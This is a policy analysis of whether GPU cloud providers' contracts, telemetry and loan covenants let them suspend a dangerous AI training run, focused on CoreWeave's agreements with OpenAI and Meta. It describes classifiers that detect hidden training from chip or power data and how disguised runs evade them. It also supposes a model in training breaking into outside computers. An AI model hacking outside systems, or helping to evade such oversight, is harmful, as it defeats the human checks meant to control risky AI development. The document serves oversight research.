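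Violating the policy is still a breach, even if it isn't a material one, so a violation could help CoreWeave keep its fees when a regulator orders a suspension. OpenAI must also make reasonable efforts to suspend any of its own users who cause it to violate the agreement, which in practice leaves enforcement to OpenAI.

### The Meta agreement

CoreWeave had signed a much looser agreement with Meta in December 2023. Its section 2(d) lets CoreWeave suspend service in its "sole discretion", without liability, for emergency maintenance, for the security or integrity of its own or its suppliers' systems, or because of a government demand. CoreWeave can decide whether to suspend for one of these purposes, but the discretion doesn't let it add others, such as general concern about a model.

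| Term | OpenAI, May 2025 | Meta, December 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Emergency maintenance | Not a ground for suspension | Ground for suspension |
| Security of CoreWeave's network | Not a ground for suspension | Ground for suspension |
| Violation of the acceptable use policy | Indemnity only; no termination | A breach; CoreWeave may terminate if it is material and Meta doesn't cure it |
| Late payment | CoreWeave may suspend over undisputed fees, after notice and time to pay | CoreWeave may suspend over any late payment |
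| Fees during a suspension | Cancelled, with one exception | No general cancellation |
| After CoreWeave terminates for breach | Service continues through a transition period | No transition period; Meta owes all remaining fees, less any resale revenue |
| If documents conflict | Exhibits outrank the main text | Main text outranks the exhibits |

The Meta agreement defines the acceptable use policy as the one on CoreWeave's website and attaches the version that was current at the time. The policy on the website dates from September 2021, so Meta presumably accepted that version, which gives CoreWeave the right to suspend at its good-faith discretion.

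CoreWeave probably has the right to suspend Meta for violating the policy. Section 3(a) of the Meta agreement makes any use that violates the policy a breach, and section 2(d), which lists three purposes for suspension, doesn't forbid suspending for others. Meta would have a respectable argument that section 2(d) prevails because the main text outranks the exhibits, but a conflict between the two is hard to find.

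### The terms that small customers accept

CoreWeave's *Terms of Service* (2022) give a customer who reserves machines very little protection. If the customer materially violates the terms, which include the acceptable use policy, CoreWeave may suspend access immediately and cancel the order at the end of the month. The customer gets a refund for the remaining term, minus a charge for the time already used, recalculated at on-demand prices. CoreWeave can also change the terms without notice.

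Nebius may suspend service for a violation of its acceptable use policy, a late payment, suspected fraud or a request from a government agency, among other reasons (Nebius, 2026). If it has a "reasonable doubt" about whether one of these grounds exists, it may suspend service for a reasonable period while it investigates. Its *Acceptable use policy* prohibits hacking, network attacks and activities that may harm third parties, and allows suspension for these without prior notice.

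Crusoe's (2026) standard terms give a customer 24 hours to correct a violation of the acceptable use policy before Crusoe may suspend access. However, another clause allows immediate suspension if the customer breaches any of a list of restrictions, including the ban on using the service in violation of the policy. Read literally, the second clause makes the 24 hours optional for Crusoe. Crusoe may also end the whole agreement on 30 days' notice without giving a reason.

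Crusoe bans "High Risk Activities", in which the use or failure of the service would reasonably be expected to cause death, injury or damage. Its examples include air traffic control, life support and weaponry. The ban covers harm from use as well as from failure, so it might apply to a dangerous training run, although cloud companies often use such clauses to keep their services out of equipment where a breakdown could kill someone.

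CoreWeave's policy is harder to apply to training. It lists phishing, cryptocurrency mining and several kinds of network abuse, but not AI training. The closest provisions are bans on unauthorised access to computers and on content that creates a risk to public safety or health, and a half-trained model isn't obviously "content". CoreWeave reserves the right to act against uses the policy doesn't list, but it would be relying on its own interpretation of a policy written for other problems. So even where CoreWeave has a broad right to suspend, it may struggle to show grounds for suspension.

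### Why OpenAI's terms are so strict

The clause may be strict because OpenAI was a large enough customer to strike out terms that small customers have to accept. But it might be strict only because any company that reserves machines for years and runs month-long jobs on them wants to be sure they will stay on.

If continuity were the whole explanation, customers who had committed to more capacity for longer would have better protection. This fits the cheaper end of the market, where customers have not paid for the assurance that a long run needs. CoreWeave can suspend customers of its ARENA trial programme whenever it likes, and they may not use the trial for production work. CoreWeave's *Spot Terms of Service*, which cover capacity sold without a guarantee, let it take machines back through a process that it may change at any time. Lambda's on-demand customers pay by the minute and can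 stop whenever they choose.

The wish for continuity explains why OpenAI would ask for a strict suspension clause, but it doesn't explain why OpenAI got one when other customers who reserve capacity did not. A start-up that reserves machines from CoreWeave under the standard terms has also bought dedicated capacity for a fixed period, and it presumably wants the machines to stay on just as much as OpenAI does. Yet CoreWeave can suspend the start-up immediately for a material violation.

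Bargaining power is a better explanation, but it can't just mean the customer's size. Meta was much richer than OpenAI, and CoreWeave was far smaller when it signed with Meta in 2023 than when it signed with OpenAI. If customer size or CoreWeave's weakness had decided the terms, Meta should have got the stricter terms.

The size of the order probably mattered more. OpenAI's first contract and its May expansion were together worth up to about $16 billion, while Meta may have had much less to offer in 2023.

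The services also differ. OpenAI's agreement covers bare metal, while Meta's extends to other cloud services on which a security problem could more easily spread between customers. This might explain why CoreWeave kept a right to suspend Meta to protect its network, but not why it gave up the right to terminate OpenAI for unlawful use. OpenAI didn't need that concession to avoid a sudden interruption, because termination would come with notice, time to cure and a transition period.

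OpenAI also obtained a right to test the security of CoreWeave's systems, which CoreWeave's public policy forbids without prior written consent. This right has little to do with continuity and looks like a concession to a customer with leverage. Two contracts are too few to be conclusive, but they suggest that most large buyers would want a strict clause and that the size of OpenAI's order helped it get one.

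OpenAI had that leverage even though it almost certainly still accounted for less than 10% of CoreWeave's revenue in early 2025. CoreWeave had no second large customer, so its dependence on Microsoft may have strengthened OpenAI's position. CoreWeave was giving up the right to refuse OpenAI that spring, when revenue shares alone would have suggested that it could refuse with little financial harm.

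### A credible report and no order

Suppose a respected research group reports that a model OpenAI is training on CoreWeave's machines has broken into outside computers. CoreWeave finds the evidence convincing, but OpenAI disputes it. OpenAI has paid all its bills, and no court or regulator has acted.

CoreWeave would have no right to suspend under the published agreement. It has received no order or binding demand, and a report by a research group is not force majeure. Calling the shutdown "maintenance" would not help, because OpenAI has to agree to planned outages. Even if the break-ins violated the acceptable use policy, CoreWeave could only ask OpenAI to cover the cost of any claims against CoreWeave.

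Termination would hardly be more useful. CoreWeave might find a separate breach, for example if OpenAI knew of a security incident affecting CoreWeave's systems and failed to report it within 72 hours. But CoreWeave would still have to give notice, allow OpenAI time to cure the breach and continue the service through the transition period.

CoreWeave could still do several things without breaching the agreement:

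- It could ask OpenAI to pause the run. OpenAI can stop its own work at any time, or agree to an outage.
- It could send the published report to a regulator or the police and ask them to act. A binding demand from an agency with authority over CoreWeave would then permit a suspension. Confidentiality clauses would limit what CoreWeave could add from its own knowledge of the customer.
- It could decline OpenAI's next order, which would leave the current run untouched.

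If the danger seemed urgent enough, CoreWeave might suspend service anyway, knowing that this broke the contract. OpenAI could ask a court to order the machines back on, sue for damages and, if CoreWeave didn't restore service in time, terminate the contract. The contract caps most damages and excludes lost revenue, but neither limit applies to "willful misconduct".

OpenAI would certainly argue that switching off its machines on purpose was wilful. CoreWeave would have a reasonable answer under New York law. In *Metropolitan Life v. Noble Lowndes* (1994), the state's highest court interpreted "willful acts" in a similar clause to mean conduct intended to harm the other party, not every deliberate breach. A suspension meant to protect the public would probably fall outside that definition, but the two contracts are worded differently, so CoreWeave could not count on winning.

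The outcome could be quite different under the other contracts, and it would also depend on what the research group had found. A model that is already breaking into computers violates the usual rules against hacking. If the report instead warned that the finished model could help someone make a weapon, the provider would have to show that training it was already a prohibited use.

| Contract | The model has broken into outside computers | The finished model could help someone make a weapon |
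|---|---|---|
| CoreWeave with OpenAI | No right to suspend | No right to suspend |
| CoreWeave with Meta | Probably a right to suspend, under the attached policy | Doubtful |
| CoreWeave's standard terms for reserved machines | Right to suspend if the violation is material | Doubtful |
| Nebius's standard terms | Right to suspend | Probably, as an activity that may harm third parties |
| Crusoe's standard terms | Probably a right to suspend, perhaps after 24 hours | Arguable, under the ban on high-risk activities |

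The standard terms are unlikely to govern a frontier training run, because a customer large enough to need one would normally negotiate its own contract. Providers are therefore likely to have the broadest rights to suspend the customers with the smallest runs.

The contracts also differ in how much evidence the provider needs. CoreWeave's public policy requires it to determine in good faith that a violation has occurred, and Crusoe's 24 hours begin only when it becomes aware of one. Nebius needs only a reasonable doubt, which a credible outside report could well create. CoreWeave and Crusoe would probably want to confirm the report first, which would require some view of what the customer was running.

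## Checking what the provider can know about a training run

A provider that wanted to confirm an outside report could start with its operating records, which show how many machines the customer has reserved, of what type, and for how long. It can also measure how much power the machines draw and how much traffic passes between them. CoreWeave continuously checks the health of its machines and network while customers use them. Heim and colleagues learned from six interviews with cloud companies in 2023 and 2024 that providers often already collected such figures to improve their services.

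On bare metal, the provider doesn't see inside the operating system, because the customer runs all the software. NVIDIA's documentation for its software for managing bare-metal clusters treats every rented machine as untrustworthy, so all monitoring has to be "out-of-band", meaning it doesn't rely on software running on the machine itself. A provider limited to this kind of monitoring doesn't see the code, the training data, the model's behaviour or any safety test results.

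A host can learn more from some other services. CoreWeave's *Hardware observability* describes a tool, installed on every server in its managed service, that reads detailed measurements from each chip. OpenAI runs its own environment, so CoreWeave may not have the tool there. CoreWeave also owns Weights & Biases, which makes software for monitoring training and evaluating models. If a lab kept its records there, CoreWeave could hold far more revealing information than any power meter provides, but its agreement with OpenAI covers only bare metal.

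Nebius and Crusoe use virtual machines, according to SemiAnalysis' *ClusterMAX 2.0*, so their own software sits between the hardware and the customer's operating system. They can take better measurements from there, but they still can't tell what a model can do.

### What the OpenAI agreement lets CoreWeave look at

CoreWeave's agreement with OpenAI further limits what CoreWeave can know. Section 4(a) bars CoreWeave from accessing, intercepting, using or sharing "Processed Customer Data", which means anything OpenAI uploads, creates or stores in its environment, including code, training data, test results and model weights (the numbers a model learns in training). CoreWeave may look at this data only as far as it must to comply with a law, subpoena, law-enforcement demand or binding demand from a regulator with authority over it. Even then, it has to notify OpenAI in writing first and help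 OpenAI seek a protective order.

Under section 4(d), CoreWeave has "no obligation (or right)" to assess the data for information that is subject to specific legal requirements. A cloud company would normally welcome having no obligation, because it is then harder to blame for what it missed. But without the right, CoreWeave couldn't decide for itself to search OpenAI's files for export-controlled material, for example.

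Section 4(i) allows CoreWeave to compile statistics only about its own performance, such as uptime, error rates, capacity utilisation and security events, and these must not be detailed enough to reveal OpenAI's data or confidential information. Confidential information includes anything CoreWeave learns by "inspection or observation" that it should reasonably understand to be confidential. This almost certainly covers the size and timing of an unannounced training run.

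This clause is hard to apply because capacity utilisation can reveal a lot about a training run. CoreWeave is clearly allowed to monitor the power draw of a building it has to keep running. But if it analysed the same figures to work out what OpenAI was training, it would struggle to describe the result as a measure of its own performance. It would probably breach both section 4(i) and section 6, which restricts how each party uses the other's confidential information.

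CoreWeave is better placed to detect security threats. Section 4(g) requires it to monitor its own systems for break-ins and suspicious activity, so it would have a duty to look for signs that a model in training was attacking its network. The agreement also states that CoreWeave doesn't monitor data sent over the internet, so it could more easily miss an attack on someone else's computers and might first hear of it from the victim.

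| Information | Can a bare-metal host observe it? | Position under the OpenAI agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Number of machines and dates | Yes | CoreWeave knows this from the orders, but must keep it confidential |
| Power draw and hardware faults | Yes | CoreWeave may monitor these to run the service |
| Traffic between machines | Volume and timing | CoreWeave may monitor this for performance and security |
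| Detailed chip activity | Partly | CoreWeave may measure utilisation if this doesn't reveal confidential information |
| Code, training data and weights | Not in normal operation | Access only under legal compulsion |
| Safety-test results | Not in normal operation | Access only under legal compulsion, if OpenAI stores them on the machines |

### Telling training from other work

Heim and colleagues thought in 2024 that providers could probably estimate a customer's total computation and tell large-scale training from other work without seeing the customer's code or data.

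The first needs little more than billing records. If a customer has $N$ chips with a peak speed of $p$ operations a second, and uses them for $t$ seconds at an average fraction $u$ of that speed, the total is

$$C = N \times p \times t \times u$$

An H100 chip can perform about $10^{15}$ operations a second. A customer with 50,000 of them for 100 days could perform at most $4.3 \times 10^{26}$ operations, or about $1.7 \times 10^{26}$ at 40% of peak speed. Both figures are above $10^{26}$, the level at which a US executive order, withdrawn in January 2025, required developers to report a training run. The total is only an upper limit on the size of any one run, because the customer may have divided the machines among several jobs. If a lab spreads its work over several providers, each provider can count only the part done on its own machines.

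For the second task, Heim and colleagues expected a large training run to have a recognisable pattern, in which tens of thousands of chips work at a steady rate and exchange data regularly but have little contact with the internet. Earlier classifiers had identified types of AI work with 95% accuracy. Heim and colleagues doubted that classifiers would be as accurate in a commercial data centre, because the earlier researchers had mostly run the jobs themselves on a few kinds of hardware. They also thought a 5% error rate might be too high if a mistake meant reporting an innocent customer to a regulator.

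More recent classifiers do better. Rahman and Tajdari (2026), in *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, used nine basic readings that chips report, such as temperature, power and memory use. They recorded about 1,400 runs on nine kinds of GPU, and their classifier separated training from other work with 98.2% accuracy. It mistook about 3% of other work for training. It caught between 43% and 87% of the hardest cases, in which training was disguised using knowledge of an earlier version of the classifier.

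Rahman and Tajdari assume that a cloud tenant controls its own programs but not the machine's operating system. A bare-metal customer controls both and could in principle feed the provider false readings. Nothing suggests that OpenAI would do this, but a provider can't rely on figures controlled by a customer it suspects. CoreWeave is therefore in much the same position as an outside inspector, who would need tamper-resistant hardware to trust the readings, according to Rahman and Tajdari.

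Measuring from outside the machine avoids this problem. In *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, Gargiulo and Kulp (2026) clamped a probe around the power cables of a single H200 chip and made 930 five-second recordings of undisguised workloads. Their classifier distinguished training, inference and non-AI computing with 97% accuracy, even for models absent from its training data. Using such a probe requires physical access, which a cloud company already has. But the method is untested on whole clusters, and CoreWeave could hardly fit probes to OpenAI's machines for this purpose without breaching section 4(i).

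A single power meter for the whole building would be simpler. In a large training run, the chips compute together and then pause to exchange results about once a second, so the building's power draw rises and falls in a regular rhythm. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) describes a program that follows this rhythm even when it drifts. With a meter that took at least two readings a second, the program detected at least 96% of undisguised runs at a false-alarm rate of 1%. The only disguise that often worked needed about two to four times as much computing in small-scale tests.

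These results come from simulated power data, and the 1% false alarm rate applies to each five-minute window. A building with no large run under way would therefore set off about three false alarms a day, although Kimpson and colleagues could reduce this greatly by combining the windows. The program also detects the rhythm rather than training itself, and some large batches of inference may have a similar rhythm. Reinforcement learning could blur the difference further, because much of its computing time is spent having the model attempt tasks, which is inference.

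A classifier would add little in OpenAI's case, since OpenAI openly rents the machines both to train models and to serve users. It would be more useful for identifying which machines to withdraw in a suspension. Nine of the ten leading model developers use CoreWeave's cloud, so CoreWeave could probably collect excellent data to build a classifier if its customers agreed.

### Why a large run is not evidence of danger

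Even if CoreWeave knew for certain that OpenAI was training a model on 50,000 chips, it would know only that OpenAI was using them for one of the purposes it rented them for. Large runs deserve attention because new capabilities and risks are likely to appear first in the models that take the most computing. But a careful developer's run could draw exactly as much power as a reckless one's. If size alone were grounds for suspension, CoreWeave would have to suspend its largest AI customers most of the time.

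The danger of a training run depends partly on the training data, what the model can do in tests, and how the lab responds to bad results. Heim and colleagues concluded that, without access to the customer's code or data, a provider can't verify which data the customer used or whether it ran a particular safety test.

They saw confidential computing as a possible way round this. A chip runs a program in a sealed environment and can issue proof of what it ran, so a lab could show that it had carried out a certain test without revealing anything else. In 2024 nobody had fully validated this approach in commercial use. It also depends on the lab's cooperation, because the seal hides from the provider whatever the lab doesn't choose to prove.

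Even a provider with full access would need the model tested, because nobody can tell what a model can do by reading its weights. GPU clouds mostly employ people to build data centres and keep the machines running, so the provider would have to hire evaluators or rely on someone else's judgment.

A provider can check whether a run has stopped much more easily than whether it should stop. If a lab promised to pause and thousands of chips went idle, the provider would easily see this in the power draw. If the lab moved the chips to inference, the provider would need a classifier to distinguish that work from training. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) proposes that data-centre operators keep a register of workloads and account for enough of their chips' time to show that no large run is under way.

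### Who could supply the grounds

A provider would therefore almost always need information from outside to justify suspending a run. The lab knows the most, but nothing in the published agreement between CoreWeave and OpenAI requires OpenAI to share its safety-test results. CoreWeave can freely use anything OpenAI publishes, since the confidentiality clause exempts public information, but labs usually publish such results when they release a model, after the run is over.

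An auditor with access to the model could make the judgment that CoreWeave can't. However, auditors normally report to whoever hired them, often the lab, and may have signed confidentiality agreements of their own.

A whistleblower could go straight to the provider during the run. CoreWeave could check little of the story beyond whether the machines were busy on the dates given. It might also worry about using a leaked document. The confidentiality clause exempts information from third parties only if CoreWeave "rightfully received" it without restrictions, and a document that an employee had no permission to share may not qualify. The whistleblower would also be taking a risk, because whistleblower laws generally protect reports to the authorities, not to an employer's suppliers.

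A regulator would be the most useful source. Its binding demands could let CoreWeave access OpenAI's data under section 4(a) and also give CoreWeave the right to suspend. But the regulator would first have to learn of the danger, and CoreWeave can't easily report it. Section 6(d) lets CoreWeave disclose confidential information only when a court, a government body or the law requires it. The agreement's cap on damages doesn't apply to breaches of confidentiality, so CoreWeave could face unlimited damages if it volunteered what it had observed about the run. Courts are often reluctant to enforce confidentiality against someone who reports a crime, but a dangerous training run may not break any law.

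### The safety case for confidentiality

Labs have a good argument for keeping these clauses strict. A thief who copied a model's weights could run the model without the lab's safeguards, and every additional person or system with access to the weights gives thieves another way to steal them. Heim and colleagues want providers to do more, but even they rejected giving providers direct access to customers' code and data. They also judged ordinary cloud security almost certainly inadequate against state-backed hackers. A company with the right to inspect the models of nine of the ten leading developers would be an extremely attractive target. Labs might also respond to inspection by moving training to their own data centres, where no outside company would see even the power draw.

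This is a strong argument for section 4(a), which protects the weights directly. It is weaker for the limits on statistics in section 4(i), because a figure for total computation or a building's power draw doesn't help anyone steal a model. Finer measurements might help, since Gargiulo and Kulp cite research that recovered the architecture and weights of neural networks from the kind of physical signals their own probe picks up. So there is a safety reason to limit how closely CoreWeave measures OpenAI's machines. It is much harder to find a safety reason to stop CoreWeave from telling a regulator that a run of a certain size is under way, and that restriction seems mainly to protect OpenAI's commercial secrets.

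## Tracing how customer contracts secure the provider's debt

A GPU cloud with the right to suspend a customer, and good grounds for doing so, may still need its lenders' permission. CoreWeave buys much of its equipment with loans secured by both the machines and the customer's contract. The lenders expect to be repaid from the customer's payments, so the loan agreements restrict what CoreWeave may do with the contract.

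CoreWeave's debt rose from $25.1 billion at the end of March 2026 to about $46.9 billion at the end of September. Its net interest expense for the third quarter was $846 million, according to EconoTimes, or roughly four times its operating income.

### How a GPU cloud borrows against a contract

CoreWeave's *Credit Agreement* (2026), for a loan of up to $3.1 billion signed in May, shows how these deals work.

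1. CoreWeave sets up a subsidiary to do the borrowing. This special-purpose borrower must keep its money and accounts separate from CoreWeave's and have at least one independent manager or director whom the lenders have approved.
2. The borrower takes over the customer contracts and buys the equipment that will serve them. It pledges nearly everything it owns to the lenders, and its immediate parent pledges the shares in the borrower.
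3. The borrower draws the loan in stages as the equipment arrives, which is why bankers call it a delayed draw term loan. Each request must include the purchase orders and the contract revenue that the new servers should earn. The lenders put up about 71% of the cost, plus fees, and CoreWeave has to find the rest.
4. The customers pay into an account that the lenders can take control of.
5. The borrower spends this money in a fixed order. Running costs such as rent and power come first, followed by the banks' fees, interest, principal and any top-up that the reserve account needs. CoreWeave gets its management fee after that, and then whatever is left, provided the loan is not in default.

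Cape Fear Advisors (2026), in *CoreWeave, the Sum of the Deals*, compared CoreWeave's seven loans of this kind and concluded that each deal's cash pays its own loan first. In the May 2026 loan, however, the cash covers running costs before it pays the lenders. This order makes sense for the lenders because the machines can't earn revenue without power.

The interest rate on a provider's loan depends heavily on who its customer is. Rates on the seven loans range from 2.25 to 13 percentage points above SOFR, the usual benchmark for dollar loans. The highest rate applies to borrowing against contracts with customers that lack an investment-grade credit rating. Lenders will also finance as much as 90% of the equipment for some customers and as little as 60% for others.

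### CoreWeave's recent loans

In July 2025 CoreWeave arranged a $2.6 billion loan for equipment to serve OpenAI. The next loan, in March 2026, was for $8.5 billion and received investment-grade ratings of A3 from Moody's and A (low) from DBRS. Latham & Watkins (2026), the law firm that represented two of the arranging banks, describes it as the first investment-grade financing secured by this kind of equipment and an associated customer contract. The customer is reportedly Meta.

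The May 2026 loan is backed by contracts with two customers, whose names CoreWeave blacked out in the filed copy. According to Kirkland (2026), CoreWeave's law firm for the deal, the loan was the first of its kind that banks sold to the wider loan market, where investors can trade it. So if CoreWeave needs majority consent from its lenders, it may be dealing with investors it has never met, and news of the request could easily get out.

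In August 2026 CoreWeave signed another loan, of $2.6 billion. The loan lasts about five years, but the customer contracts backing it last about three on average (Global Data Center Hub, 2026, *The Contracts Run Three Years. CoreWeave's Newest Debt Runs Five*). CoreWeave will have repaid part of the loan when the contracts end, but it will need renewals or new customers to repay the rest. A customer whose training run it had suspended would be less likely to renew.

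The newest loan, from December 2026, is again for equipment to serve Meta. Investors offered more than $8 billion for the six-year, $4.3 billion loan, according to EconoTimes' *CoreWeave Sets Terms on $4.3 Billion GPU-Backed Loan as Stock Slips* (2026). The interest rate is three percentage points above SOFR.

| Loan | Maximum | Owed in September 2026 | Customers behind it | Guarantee from CoreWeave itself |
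|---|---|---|---|---|
| July 2025 | $2.6 billion | $2.3 billion | OpenAI | For one of the two borrowers |
| March 2026 | $8.5 billion | $4.6 billion | Reportedly Meta | None |
| May 2026 | $3.1 billion | $2.7 billion | Two, names blacked out | Yes |
| August 2026 | $2.6 billion | $1.6 billion | Several shorter contracts | Yes |
| December 2026 | $4.3 billion | Not yet signed | Meta | Not established |

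Three older loans, from 2023 to 2025, had another $6.4 billion outstanding in September. By Cape Fear's figures, loans secured by customer contracts totalled $17.6 billion, a little over a third of CoreWeave's debt. The rest was mostly bonds and credit from equipment suppliers, for which CoreWeave itself is liable.

### What a suspension would do to the May 2026 loan

Under section 6.10(a) of the May 2026 agreement, the borrower needs written consent from lenders holding more than half of the loan to suspend, cancel or terminate a customer contract if doing so would reasonably be expected to have a "Material Adverse Effect". The effect must be on the borrower's business, its ability to pay on time or the lenders' rights. The test is harm to the borrower, which has two customers, rather than to CoreWeave as a whole. A suspension lasting months would almost certainly meet this test, while one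 of a few hours almost certainly would not.

If the borrower suspends a contract without the required consent, it has 30 days to correct the breach. If it doesn't, the breach becomes an event of default, and the lenders can demand repayment.

Under a second clause, section 7.01(m), it is a default if the customer contracts are "at any time for any reason" suspended or enjoined (blocked by a court), even if the lenders consented or the harm was small. The borrower can avoid the default by replacing the contract within 90 days with a similar one from a comparable customer. The bank that administers the loan may allow more time.

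The simpler remedy of switching the service back on would probably also work, although the clause does not mention it. The lenders can demand repayment only while a default continues, so they would find it hard to call in the loan under this clause if CoreWeave suspended a customer for a week and then restored access.

CoreWeave could also argue that it had suspended only the customer's access to the machines, whereas both clauses refer to suspending a contract. This argument would be fairly good under a contract like Meta's, which does not generally cancel the fees during a suspension. It would be much weaker under a contract like OpenAI's, which does cancel them, because the lenders could reply that a contract without service or payment is suspended in every way they care about. A smaller argument is that Section 7.01(m) refers to "the Master Services Agreements" in the plural, so perhaps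 both customers' contracts would have to be suspended, though a court might well find that reading too clever.

The words "for any reason" also cover a suspension ordered by a court or regulator. CoreWeave could therefore comply with the law and its customer contract and still face a default on the loan. It would have some protection, because the lenders' right to demand repayment applies to a default "caused by any Credit Party", meaning the borrower or one of its subsidiaries. CoreWeave could argue that the regulator caused the default, but the lenders might answer that the borrower caused it by choosing that customer or failing to replace the contract in time.

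The loan treats other changes to a customer contract differently:

| What happens | Do the lenders have to consent? | When does it become a default? |
|---|---|---|
| The customer leaves the machines idle and keeps paying | No | It doesn't |
| The borrower suspends the contract | Yes, if the harm to the borrower is material | After 30 days if it lacked a necessary consent; after 90 days in any case, unless it replaces the contract |
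| A court or regulator forces a suspension | No | After 90 days, unless the borrower replaces the contract |
| The borrower changes an important term | Yes, if the harm to the borrower is material | Immediately, if it lacked a necessary consent |
| The contracts end early | Yes, if the borrower ends them and the harm is material | Immediately |

The first row matters most for safety. If a customer agrees to pause its training run and keeps paying for the machines, the lenders are not harmed. If CoreWeave were worried about a run, its lenders would have good reason to prefer that CoreWeave ask the customer to pause.

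### Cash, reserves and repayment

The customer may respond to a suspension by claiming that CoreWeave has broken the contract. Under the May 2026 loan, a material breach that allows either side to terminate triggers a "cash trap". The borrower still pays its running costs and its lenders, but it must put the remaining money into a locked account, and CoreWeave receives no management fee or profit from the deal until the breach is over. Three of CoreWeave's other recent loans also have cash traps for a breach of the customer contract, according to Cape Fear Advisors.

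If the customer then gives notice of termination and CoreWeave does not cure the breach in time, section 7.01(m) appears to make this a default with no 90-day grace period. A customer that was wrongly suspended could therefore put CoreWeave in default with its lenders by leaving, which would give the customer a strong position in any negotiation.

Over any three months, the borrower's income after running costs must also be at least 1.35 times the interest and scheduled principal due. The borrower keeps a reserve equal to the next three months' interest and one month's principal. A suspension that cancels the customer's fees would lower the ratio of income to debt payments and might force the borrower to use the reserve.

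CoreWeave can cure a missed principal or interest payment, or a failed income ratio, by putting in more of its own money. It can do this without limit until about the end of December 2026, and afterwards in at most three months out of any four. So if CoreWeave had enough cash, it could carry the loan through a short suspension. But putting in money does not cure the separate default for a suspended contract.

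The borrower could not immediately rent idle machines on the open market to make up the income, even if other customers were waiting. Section 6.10(g) bars it from selling computing services except in connection with the two customer contracts. CoreWeave blacked out the details of an exception for some equipment. The borrower may also propose a replacement customer under one of the contracts, usually with the lenders' consent.

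If a default continues, lenders holding more than half of the loan can demand immediate repayment and seize the equipment. Before the third anniversary of signing, the borrower would also owe an early-repayment penalty. In the first year, the penalty is the present value of the interest the lenders would have earned until November 2031. It then falls to 2% of the loan, and finally to 1%.

The loan has no clause that forces early repayment just because a contract is suspended. But if the customer pays damages for breaking the contract, the borrower must use them to repay the lenders within five business days.

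Lenders would often have good reasons not to use these powers. They would take over thousands of used processors that lose value every month, and a customer that wanted its machines back would probably still be willing to pay. They might prefer to waive the default for a fee or a higher interest rate. The history of CoreWeave's 2024 loan suggests that its lenders do negotiate. The *Fifth Amendment to Credit Agreement* (2025) lists four earlier amendments in less than a year, one of which included a limited waiver. But a lender willing to waive a default can still set the terms, and CoreWeave could not know them before it acted.

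### The loan behind OpenAI's contract

The July 2025 loan has a stricter income test than the May 2026 loan, at least for a short suspension. CoreWeave's *First Amendment to Credit Agreement and Parent Guarantee and Pledge Agreement* (2026) requires the amounts billed and received under the OpenAI contract over three months to be at least 85% of CoreWeave's projection. If billing were otherwise on plan, a complete suspension of about two weeks would fail the test. CoreWeave could again cover the shortfall with its own money, but since October 2026 it has been able to do so in only three months out of four.

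The formula compares what CoreWeave bills in months 1 to 3 with the cash it expects in months 13 to 15, a basis labelled "net 360". This suggests that OpenAI has almost a year to pay its invoices. If so, a suspension might not affect CoreWeave's cash for a year. It would show up much sooner in the 85% test, which counts bills as well as payments.

The loan also makes it hard to change OpenAI's contract. The borrower may not change an important term in a way that is material and adverse to the lenders. For other changes that are material to the lenders, it needs the consent of the two lead banks, Morgan Stanley and MUFG, as long as each still holds more than half of its original share of the loan. A new right to suspend OpenAI on safety grounds would almost certainly be a material change, and the banks could easily regard it as adverse. The loan terms could therefore block such a clause even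 if CoreWeave and OpenAI agreed on it.

Under a September 2025 addition to the 2024 loan, if CoreWeave agrees to cut the price or length of a customer contract that secures the loan, its repayments do not fall unless the lenders consent. CoreWeave has to find the difference elsewhere. Repayments can also rise, because each quarter CoreWeave must repay enough to keep the expected income from the contracts at 1.4 times the remaining debt payments, or to keep the loan below a set share of the equipment's value, whichever requires the larger repayment. If a large contract ended early, the expected income would drop and CoreWeave would have to repay faster.

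The July 2025 loan defines OpenAI's contract as a master services agreement dated March 7, 2025, and covers one order form under it. The OpenAI agreement that CoreWeave published, with its strict limits on suspension, is dated May 2025, which complicates reading it alongside the loan.

The May agreement seems more likely to cover different orders than to have replaced the March one, because CoreWeave and its lenders still used the March date when they rewrote the loan's definition in December 2025. The same two companies signed both agreements about two months apart, so the terms are probably similar. But the published agreement doesn't show whether CoreWeave may suspend the particular machines that this loan paid for.

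### Does non-recourse lending protect CoreWeave?

The March 2026 loan is non-recourse, so if the borrower defaults, its lenders can claim the borrower's equipment and contract but, with limited exceptions, nothing else that CoreWeave owns. In principle, this makes a suspension less financially risky, because CoreWeave could survive losing the deal.

This loan covers up to 90% of the machines' cost, so CoreWeave would have relatively little of its own money in them and would mainly be giving up future profits. The customer is reportedly Meta, which CoreWeave has the broadest published right to suspend. If Meta's 2023 master agreement governs the contract behind the loan, CoreWeave would have both a usable right to suspend and a limited loss, which is an unusual combination.

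This protection is limited, however. CoreWeave owed $4.6 billion on the March 2026 loan in September, about a tenth of its total debt. It has guaranteed all its other loans secured by customer contracts, though its guarantee of the July 2025 loan covers only one of the two borrowers. Lenders on a guaranteed loan can pursue CoreWeave itself for whatever the borrower can't pay.

A default could also spread from one loan to others. The May 2026 loan's clause on defaults elsewhere covers only the borrower, its subsidiaries and its immediate parent, so a default on another of CoreWeave's loans would not automatically cause a default on this one. But a default on the May 2026 loan could lead the lenders to call on CoreWeave's guarantee. If CoreWeave then failed to pay, its bondholders and other lenders could probably declare defaults too, because bonds and bank loans usually treat a large unpaid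 debt as a default.

Non-recourse lenders also have a reason to control the customer contract more closely, because they can't rely on CoreWeave to repay them and have to make sure the customer pays. The March 2026 loan has one cash trap for a CoreWeave bankruptcy and another for a breach of the customer contract. After a bankruptcy, the lenders could keep the deal's spare cash rather than let it go to CoreWeave's other creditors.

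If CoreWeave suspended the customer and accepted a default, the lenders could take over the borrower. They would then own machines that the customer still wanted to use and was ready to pay for, so they would presumably hire another company to switch them back on and run them. CoreWeave would have stopped the training run only for as long as the takeover lasted. Non-recourse lending therefore protects CoreWeave from some of the cost of a suspension, but it leaves the final decision with the lenders, who have the most to gain from ending the suspension.

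The lenders' veto is financial, since CoreWeave's own staff control the power and the network. A lender can't stop them from switching off a cluster. It can only make the consequences more expensive, which would take weeks or months. In an emergency, that delay might be long enough for a provider to suspend a run, call the authorities and get a binding order before the 30 days were over.

### The bond sell-off

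CoreWeave's debt rose by $25.9 billion in the first nine months of 2026, according to Cape Fear, but only about $8 billion of that was in loans against customer contracts. Most of the rest came from ordinary and convertible bonds, which are unsecured. Bondholders have no say over customer contracts, so this borrowing leaves CoreWeave freer to suspend a customer, as long as investors are willing to lend.

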